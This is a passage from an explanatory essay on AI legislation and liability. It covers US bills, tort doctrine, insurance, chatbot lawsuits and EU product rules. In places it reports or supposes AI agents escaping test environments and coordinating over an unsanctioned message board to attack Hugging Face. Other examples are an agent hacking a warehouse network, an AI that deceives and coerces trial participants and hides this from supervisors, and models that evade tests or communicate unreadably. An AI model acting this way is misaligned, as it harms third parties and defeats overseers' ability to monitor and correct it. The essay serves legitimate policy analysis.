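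Supporters of independent verifiers also have a reasonable case. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, argued in an endorsement collected by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. But companies might choose the most lenient verifier. Bullock raises this concern about Illinois, whose law has AI companies pay their own auditors, and thinks that federal licensing of auditors and conflict-of-interest rules could prevent it. Government testing avoids this problem, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier OpenAI proposal, warned that a requirement to test before release binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. The institute added that with roughly five frontier companies, government testing might be both faster and more independent.

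The fines in the July version of FRONTIER were much heavier than California's. The ordinary penalty would have been up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the sponsor's summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The invented agent would earn its maker about $5.5 million a day, which is still more than the fine for a single continuing violation. Defying an emergency order would have cost up to $10 million a day, with criminal charges for wilful violations.

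### Two weaker drafts

The revised FRONTIER Act developed from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and put it in charge of licensed auditors. CAISI could have punished a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for refusing access to records. Bullock, who works on AI law, called the draft the best federal framework proposed up to that point, but found that it might not have required developers to act on what the auditors found.

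In return, the draft would have preempted for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Supporters of preemption argue that one federal rule is better than fifty state rules, and that states lack the expertise to supervise a frontier developer. Bullock partly agrees. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replacing state rules on the same subjects, but he thought the draft's wording would have preempted much more than that, making the bill harmful on balance. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft.

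Over the following six months the sponsors gave up most of the preemption. The version they introduced in July displaced state law only on those three subjects, and the December version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the December version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Dropping preemption may explain his absence, which suggests that a bill strong enough for Democrats could struggle to attract Republicans.

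Anthropic's own draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October, surprised people who expected the company to ask for more. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), it would have limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and required officials to prove the danger to a court. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

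The Commerce Department had not needed a court to stop Fable 5 in June. Requiring proof of imminent catastrophe would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also protect a company whose model's goals are merely in doubt. Anthropic said that the draft's wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it. In November, Dario Amodei set out tougher proposals of his own.

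### Eighteen months

Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law. METR tracks the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. A length of eight hours would become 256 hours, or more than six working weeks.

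This illustrates the lag and is not a forecast, because the trend may slow and ability at software tasks is only part of what makes a system dangerous. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported in 2025, the factor would be about six. But the 18 months start only when the bill becomes law. If that took another six months, the total wait would be two years and the factor, at the faster pace, would be about 100, so evaluators would be testing systems very different from those the drafters had in mind.

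The delay would give CAISI time to write standards and hire evaluators. Without it, a handful of officials might end up approving models they had no time to examine. Although the EU waited a year between imposing its duties and enforcing them, its AI Office was still short of staff.

SAFE's emergency halting orders, by contrast, would be available almost at once. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, describes them as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). An agent caught attacking a power grid would probably qualify, but one that behaves well while its developers argue about its goals would not, and Carlsmith worries most about that case. SAFE would therefore do little about such agents in its first year and a half.

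The White House can move faster than this. One of its bodies, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But the next president can cancel the policy in a day, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI.

### Do accidents produce rules?

Carlsmith expects frightening incidents to bring new laws, and 2026 is the first real test of that prediction for AI agents. In support of their bill, Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and her co-sponsor, Don Beyer, says recent incidents make action urgent. Before July, no bill in Congress would have put government evaluators inside AI companies, but a bipartisan draft proposed doing so by December.

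The incidents probably advanced existing ideas more than they created new ones. Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft in June, before the agents' attacks became public, and Trahan gave Mythos as the reason. The FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, but it had been under revision for seven weeks. Two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had introduced an AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Its text, on Congress.wiki, lists "scheming behaviors" and self-replication among the things that government testers should analyse. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

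Sceptics reply that attention fades or drifts towards misuse. The claim that it fades has not held up so far, because the two strongest bills came more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in. There is better evidence that it drifts towards misuse. During the September alarm, Cruz said his negotiations concerned biological and nuclear threats. He had earlier cancelled a committee session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety. Anthropic's draft gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as its examples. Misuse may be easier to legislate about than a model's goals because it has identifiable culprits and familiar agencies to deal with them.

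The incidents were also relatively mild, with no deaths and fairly little lasting damage. After a worse one, legislators might pass a bill within weeks. They might equally pass a hurried law that addresses only what had just gone wrong, such as internet access during tests, and doesn't require anyone to examine the next system's goals.

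## How liability is meant to deter, and why very large harms escape it

Even without a new law from Congress, people harmed by an AI agent can sue under tort law, which makes people pay for wrongs other than breaking a contract. In theory, a company won't deploy an agent if it expects to pay more in damages than the deployment would earn.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) argues that liability is the most direct answer to the externality, because it makes developers pay for the risks they create. Officials wouldn't need to know how to make a model safe, which nobody knows yet. The company would have to work that out, or delay deployment until it could. Liability also doesn't depend on a capability threshold, so doubt about a model's goals should raise the damages its developer expects to pay, whatever the model's size.

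### What a victim has to prove

Suppose the hypothetical coding agent goes on sale, and a customer asks it to cut computing costs. The agent breaks into a nearby warehouse's network to use its computers, and in doing so shuts down the warehouse's refrigeration software. Medicines worth $5 million spoil. Neither the developer nor the customer intended any of this.

*Negligence* is carelessness that causes harm. The warehouse would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the loss. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Causation may be the hardest part to prove. If the developer skipped a safety test, the warehouse must also show that the test would have prevented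 the break-in, which is difficult when nobody can trace why the model acted as it did. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be lenient about this where the carelessness is plain, as they were in asbestos cases.

It is also unclear what counts as reasonable care in such a young industry. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, who thinks the norms of AI are too new for tort law to rely on. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says that American courts ask what practice would be reasonable, even if that is stricter than what companies commonly do, and that voluntary safety standards can therefore carry legal weight.

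*Product liability* depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. The warehouse would usually have to show a design defect, meaning that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the loss. That is hard if nobody knows how to build a reliably safe agent. Courts also haven't settled whether software is a product or a service. The rules generally require a commercial sale, so if the developer's own engineers had been running the agent internally, the warehouse would probably have to rely on negligence.

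*Strict liability* makes the defendant pay however careful it was. Courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If courts put frontier AI in this category, the warehouse would only have to show that the agent caused the loss and that the loss came from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. Weil wants courts to do this but doesn't expect them to by default. Ramakrishnan opposes it, partly because developers would hold back useful abilities that some users might abuse.

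Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether deploying a model can itself be negligent. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil compares the developer to a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer who told a jury that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent would be inviting extra damages, because that impossibility would be a reason not to release the model. His precedents show that a plaintiff could make this argument, but not that it would win against an AI developer.

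Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. A jury could infer it solely from the fact that a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Breaking into the warehouse's network would qualify, so the warehouse's owner would not need to find an expert willing to testify against a frontier developer.

### A company can only lose what it has

Any frontier developer can pay $5 million. Now suppose that a deployment would earn a company $10 billion but carries a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $20 billion. The company would not deploy if it had to bear the whole loss. But it is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. It therefore deploys and comes out $5 billion ahead on average. The other $15 billion of expected harm falls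 on people whom nobody will compensate.

A company that can't pay the full damages is "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Such people take part in risky activities too often and take too little care.

Suppose that $4 billion of extra testing and monitoring would halve the chance of catastrophe, cutting expected harm from $20 billion to $10 billion and the company's own expected loss from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. Under strict liability, the company won't pay for the testing, because it would spend $4 billion to save $2.5 billion. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing if things go wrong. If courts would regard the extra testing as reasonable care, the company will pay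 for it, because spending $4 billion removes the whole $5 billion expected loss.

The company still deploys after testing, because it makes $6 billion after the cost of testing, while the $10 billion of expected harm from the remaining half a percent of risk falls on others. A court could hold that the release itself was negligent, as Ramakrishnan thinks possible, but then the company again risks a judgment it can't pay in full. Negligence liability therefore does more to make companies deploy carefully than to stop them deploying.

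Near-certain ruin can even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that is still in court over a harm it has caused and can't pay for. Its best hope of survival may be to rush into something even riskier and more profitable. If that fails too, its owners lose little more, because they were about to lose everything.

An existential catastrophe is the extreme case, because it would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the claim. Weil also says in the AXRP interview that, in almost every American state, damages for a death don't include the value of the dead person's life to that person. If a court applied this rule literally, a quick and painless human extinction would produce no damages. He doesn't expect a court to be so literal, but he would like legislatures to fix the rule.

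### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the risk the company took.

Weil imagines an AI system that is running a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

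With those figures, the company's expected payment is the full $2 billion only if the near miss was certain to happen. If it was less likely, the award has to be larger. In the earlier example, the company ignored $15 billion of expected harm. If a near miss has a 10 percent chance of happening, each one must cost the company $150 billion on top of ordinary damages, because 10 percent of that is $15 billion. The company's expected bill then rises from $5 billion to $20 billion, which is more than the $10 billion it would earn, so it holds back.

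In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for dividing such a sum among the victims:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one victim's punitive award, and N is the expected harm that is too large to compensate. CP is that victim's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of injury reduce the risk of catastrophe, relative to how much they reduce the injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the compensable injuries.

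Suppose the near miss would do $1 billion of damage and has a 10 percent chance of happening. The expected damage, CT, is then $100 million. If N is the missing $15 billion and the injury is typical, a victim who lost $1 million would receive $150 million, and a thousand such victims would receive $150 billion in total.

The scheme relies on near misses coming first. If the probability of a near miss were below 3 percent, the award needed to recover $15 billion would exceed the company's $500 billion, and the company would again be judgment-proof. Below 1 percent, even taking everything the company owns after each near miss wouldn't outweigh the $10 billion gain. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if such warnings are unlikely, although he notes that companies only have to expect them. The agents that attacked real targets in 2026 make warnings look more likely than they did when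 he wrote. But a system that waits until it can succeed, the case Carlsmith worries about, might give no warning.

Near misses must also resemble the catastrophe if punitive damages for them are to help prevent it. For example, a company might train its agents not to deceive trial participants without changing whatever would make them seize power. It would then avoid the punitive damages without reducing the larger risk.

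Finally, a victim must be able to identify the system responsible and show a loss that the law recognises. Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project in July was a clear warning, but it did no real-world harm, so there was little to sue for. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging it. The company may spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself, yet existing tort law gives it no claim. Identifying the system responsible is harder with open-weight models. A developer that runs its own model keeps logs, but when an attacker runs a model from published weights, victims may be unable to prove which model it was.

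Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court limits how far they can exceed a victim's actual loss. Weil's proposed awards are 200 times the loss in the clinical trial and 150 times in the longer example. He thinks courts are unlikely to change these rules themselves and that legislation will probably be needed, but he also says legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

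### Sharing the bill with competitors

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible developer can't. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails.

Suppose there are five frontier developers, each worth $500 billion, and one of them causes a $2 trillion catastrophe. It pays $500 billion, and the other four split the remaining $1.5 trillion, paying $375 billion each, so victims receive everything they are owed. If the chance of catastrophe was 1%, each competitor faced an expected loss of $3.75 billion before the deployment from a decision it didn't make. That gives it a strong reason to find out what the fifth company is doing.

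The deploying company still weighs a loss of $5 billion against a gain of $10 billion. Any extra restraint has to come from its four competitors, who together stand to lose $15 billion on average. They could pay the company $6 billion to wait and all five would be better off, though each competitor would prefer the others to pay. Friedman expects them to agree on audits, safety practices and shared alignment tools instead, and suggests an antitrust exemption to make clear that such agreements are legal.

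A company may be less careful if others share its losses. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before anyone else pays. He would also make riskier companies pay a larger share, judging risk by measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Like capability thresholds, these measures are easy to check but do not measure alignment.

The industry as a whole can also be judgment-proof. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, more than six times the combined worth of the five invented companies. The scheme only divides up damages that a court has already awarded, so it has no effect if victims can't win their case.

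### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance could also make the developer bear the full expected loss. A fair premium for $2 trillion of cover against a 1 percent risk would be $20 billion. No profit-seeking company in this position would buy the policy voluntarily, because three-quarters of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. If the law required the policy, the premium would exceed the $10 billion gain from deployment, so the company would not deploy.

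Weil would require more insurance cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough capital instead. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. The requirement would apply before deployment, and it would help when a developer's leaders don't believe in the danger, because they would still have to convince a more cautious company.

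But nobody sells a $2 trillion policy. In the AXRP interview, Weil said he understood that the largest policies tend to be around $10 billion. If the law required the full $2 trillion, it would in effect ban the deployment, however well aligned the model was. If it required only $10 billion, a fair premium for the catastrophe would be $100 million, which the company would hardly notice. And if the catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer, the insurer has the same reason as the developer to ignore losses beyond its own assets.

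Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to make the insured more careful when insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful when insurers can't. An insurer can check whether a developer has installed monitoring, but it has no better way than anyone else to check a model's goals. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, says that whether strict liability fits depends on the nature of the remaining risk, who can reduce it and who can insure it. A $2 trillion catastrophe would not be insurable, though a loss such as spoiled medicines probably would be.

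Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, is more hopeful and takes nuclear power as the precedent. Trout argues that mandatory insurance would direct money into modelling risks and designing safer systems, which would help later regulation. Trout doesn't propose insurance as a substitute for regulation.

### Can a jury price a catastrophe that didn't happen?

All these schemes require someone to estimate a probability, and in Weil's that is a jury. He suggests that experts use model evaluations to estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the model could follow it and the chance that it would if it could. The second estimate is about alignment, and it is unreliable when models recognise that they are being tested. In the $2 trillion example, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent would award $15 billion for a near miss, while one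 that put it at 10 percent would award $1.5 trillion.

Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and have to make it earlier than a jury, which would already have seen how the system failed. He also argues that juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they don't tend to guess too high or too low. That is a good answer for ordinary damages but a weaker one for very large damages, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, so juries that guess too high can't make up for those that guess too low.

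Delay also weakens deterrence. If the company in the example expected to pay everything five years after deployment, and discounted future costs at 15 percent a year, it would count the $20 billion as slightly less than $10 billion today, and would deploy after all. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) also raises the concerns that legal doctrine might develop too slowly for frontier AI and that irrational developers might deploy anyway. In reply, Weil proposes passing a statute early, so that companies know the rules before the first case, and requiring insurance, so that they start paying as soon as they deploy.

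### Lawsuits as a reason not to look

If a developer finds deception when testing its model and deploys it anyway, a future plaintiff can use the test results to show that the developer knew about the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling for frontier AI because society depends on the developers themselves to discover what their models might do. The invented company's legal department might ask its researchers to stop writing down their doubts about the agent.

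Careful testing can also help a company in court as evidence of reasonable care. Under Weil's proposal, a jury would judge the risk by what the company knew or should have known, so ignorance wouldn't be a complete defence. But a plaintiff would still find it much easier to prove what a company knew from its own test results than what it would have learned from tests it never ran.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could change the incentive by making a developer pay extra damages if it caused harm and hadn't looked for the danger, or hadn't hired credible outside evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who hadn't hired such evaluators would be personally liable. They couldn't pay for a $2 trillion disaster either, but they could lose their homes and savings as well as their shares. He doubts even this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate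 the risks and give independent people the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

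## Liability in practice: courts, new statutes and insurers

The lawsuits that have changed AI products most so far concern teenagers' use of chatbots, not autonomous agents. They show that liability can change a product when there is a victim, a family willing to sue and a well-known company.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. She claimed negligence and defective design. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.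 She also declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

No jury decided whether the app caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not publish.

By then Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It made the change in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son's death. Besides the lawsuits, the company faced an inquiry by federal regulators into companion chatbots, a newly passed California law about them, and a bill to ban them for minors, which Senator Josh Hawley had introduced the day before the company announced its decision. According to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would also create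 criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April.

OpenAI moved faster, introducing parental controls within five weeks of being sued over a teenager's death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. More families sued the company that November.

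The Raines also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into about a week to launch its model before a Google announcement. If a jury accepted such a claim, the developer would pay damages for rushing, which a race encourages. But both companies kept their chatbots available. They restricted what some users could do with them, and adults noticed little difference.

### Character.AI in bankruptcy

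Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and it partly blames the lawsuits against it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had contributed to its shortage of cash. Its chief executive spoke of "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

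The running costs look like the bigger problem. Bot Mutiny relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, so even matching its best month would have left it more than $4 million short before legal fees.

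It is unclear how much people with claims against Character.AI can collect now that it has filed for bankruptcy. The company owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In early December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. If creditors shared $32 million in proportion to what they are owed, and debts were $50 million, each would get 64 cents on the dollar. In practice, secured lenders and the lawyers running the case are paid first, and people with injury claims usually come after them. Disney's $20 million, which CBS News describes as the price of a non-exclusive licence, might add to the money available. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the court will treat the lawsuits.

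This only partly tests whether damages can be collected, because the best-known families had settled nine months earlier, in cases where Google was a co-defendant and could easily pay. Someone with a newer claim who cannot sue Google may depend on what is left.

The case also bears on the problem of companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and its platform has now sold for about 3 percent of that. The hypothetical company in the earlier examples could lose its whole $500 billion, but a real developer's value might collapse along with its reputation long before a court awarded damages, and victims could collect only from what was left.

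The chatbot will keep running under its new owner. Buyers in this kind of sale normally take the assets without the old debts, so a product can stay in use without its new owner being liable for harm it caused before the sale.

### When the software acts on its own

Some companies have argued that their software was to blame rather than the company. A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about refunds, and in 2024 the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

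California has since made this a general rule. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a state law, in effect since 1 January 2026, that bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still argue that their AI didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

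In the first prominent dispute over an agent, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, because its Comet browser was shopping on Amazon for users without Amazon's permission. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, but about a week later an appeals court put the order on hold while it considered the case. A court can evidently order a company to stop an agent quickly, at least when another company objects and the facts are fairly clear. But Perplexity intended its agent to shop on Amazon, so the case did not raise the question of whether the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

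The Hugging Face break-in raises that question. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its complaint relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly gains access to a computer without permission or causes someone else to do so. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data from Hugging Face and introduced a "computer contaminant" into its systems.

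The word "knowingly" is a problem for LASST because OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. LASST may also have to explain why it can sue, because the computer crime law gives that right to the owner of a computer who suffers a loss, and the computers belonged to Hugging Face.

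On 16 November, California filed its own lawsuit over the attack. A state can generally seek penalties and court orders without having lost anything itself, which makes it a more promising plaintiff than a nonprofit. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The objection has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have had incidents too. Whether OpenAI is being singled out also matters for deterrence, because a lawsuit against one developer will change its competitors' behaviour only if they expect to be sued too. By early December there was no publicly known ruling in either case.

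### Whose intent?

On 30 September, the day after LASST sued, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on attacks by rogue agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal law has a role in such cases, but that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

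In the invented case of the coding agent that broke into a warehouse's network, a prosecutor could show that the break-in happened and still have nobody to charge. The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Neither the customer nor the developer intended a break-in, and the law doesn't recognise the agent as a person who can form an intent.

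Treating the agent as an employee of its developer or customer doesn't solve this. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. But as the legal research group LawAI points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, this liability requires the employee to have committed a tort, and an agent without legal duties can't commit one.

LawAI describes two solutions. A court could ask whether the act would have been illegal if a human had done it, which would need no new kind of legal entity and resembles Ramakrishnan's suggestion that juries infer negligence from such acts. Or legislators could place legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights. LawAI prefers the second in some cases, because agents may soon do things no human could do, such as delegating work to copies of themselves or communicating in artificial languages, and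 jurors would struggle to imagine a person doing the same. The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of copies of a model exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, already has no obvious human equivalent. It also isn't obvious which copy could be treated as knowing what the others were doing.

Either approach only establishes that the agent did something wrong. Somebody would still have to pay, and an agent has no money.

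Evidence may also get harder to find. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, asked Congress to require developers to preserve their agents' written reasoning. Those records could show a court what a supervisor would have noticed, and when. But Hobbhahn warned that within 12 months models might develop language that people can't understand, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

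Ohm was more optimistic about civil law. He thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already be used against AI companies, because judges can adapt old principles to new situations. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he also wanted Congress to let consumers sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law, and to impose strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected to a cyberattack by an agent. Strict liability would remove the need to prove intent, but his version would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was physically hurt.

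### Bills to expand liability, and to limit it

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley had described it as making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The version 葉 summarises would amend the federal hacking law. An agent's operator would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government.

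The bill addresses the problem of intent by basing liability on the company's knowledge rather than the agent's. That knowledge would be easy to prove for a frontier developer, since these companies measure their models' hacking ability before release and often publish the results. A company would gain little by avoiding tests, because the bill also covers what it "should have known". However, "reckless" suggests a higher standard than a failure to take reasonable care, so how much a prosecutor has to prove would depend on the final wording.

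Criminal penalties would also deter executives in cases where damages wouldn't, because the fear of prison doesn't depend on how much the company can pay. Murphy said that executives could go to jail over the damage their products cause.

The bill has the same weakness on alignment as the capability thresholds, because a developer could probably satisfy it with filters and monitoring. Doubts about an agent's goals would matter only as evidence of which safeguards were reasonable. The bill would not cover a system that gained power through persuasion or fraud without breaking into anything.

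Hawley's position is unusual among Republicans and, Roll Call notes, puts him at odds with the White House. At the hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Hawley had already worked with Democrats on liability. In 2025 he and Dick Durbin of Illinois introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The Act would settle nationally whether AI systems are products, a question the Florida judge answered for only one case. Developers would be liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

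In the House, Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Easier suits for third parties matter because customers accepted the developer's terms, while third parties such as the warehouse's owner and Hugging Face never agreed to any.

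Other legislators want to reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes made by professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use their models. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation about the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour. A developer that had been reckless would lose the protection. The bill's supporters can argue that a doctor is well placed to check a model's advice, and that developers would become more open. The first argument is much weaker for an agent that acts for hours without anyone checking each step.

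None of these proposals had become law by early December.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU is further ahead. Its revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except free and open-source software developed outside a business. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

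The directive makes even that easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale, if they come from updates or anything else it still controls. This rule suits AI because developers change their models constantly and usually run them on their own computers.

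But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data files. The family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot could claim, but the warehouse's owner couldn't, because the medicines were business property. Hugging Face couldn't claim either. Most of what agents have attacked so far belongs to businesses or governments.

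A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. Since nobody can yet verify a model's goals, a developer might argue that hidden misalignment is such a defect. A victim could answer that the developer's own test results had given reason to doubt the model's alignment. Member states can disallow the defence for certain products, so the outcome could differ from country to country.

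A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses bring claims based on fault. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. The warehouse's owner would therefore have to rely on national negligence law and face the difficulties of proof described earlier.

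### What insurers will cover

Insurers could restrain deployment without any new law by refusing to cover it, and some have started to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, defined broadly enough to include systems that write text or code. If the customer that bought the coding agent had a general liability policy with this exclusion, its insurer would not pay for the warehouse's spoiled medicines.

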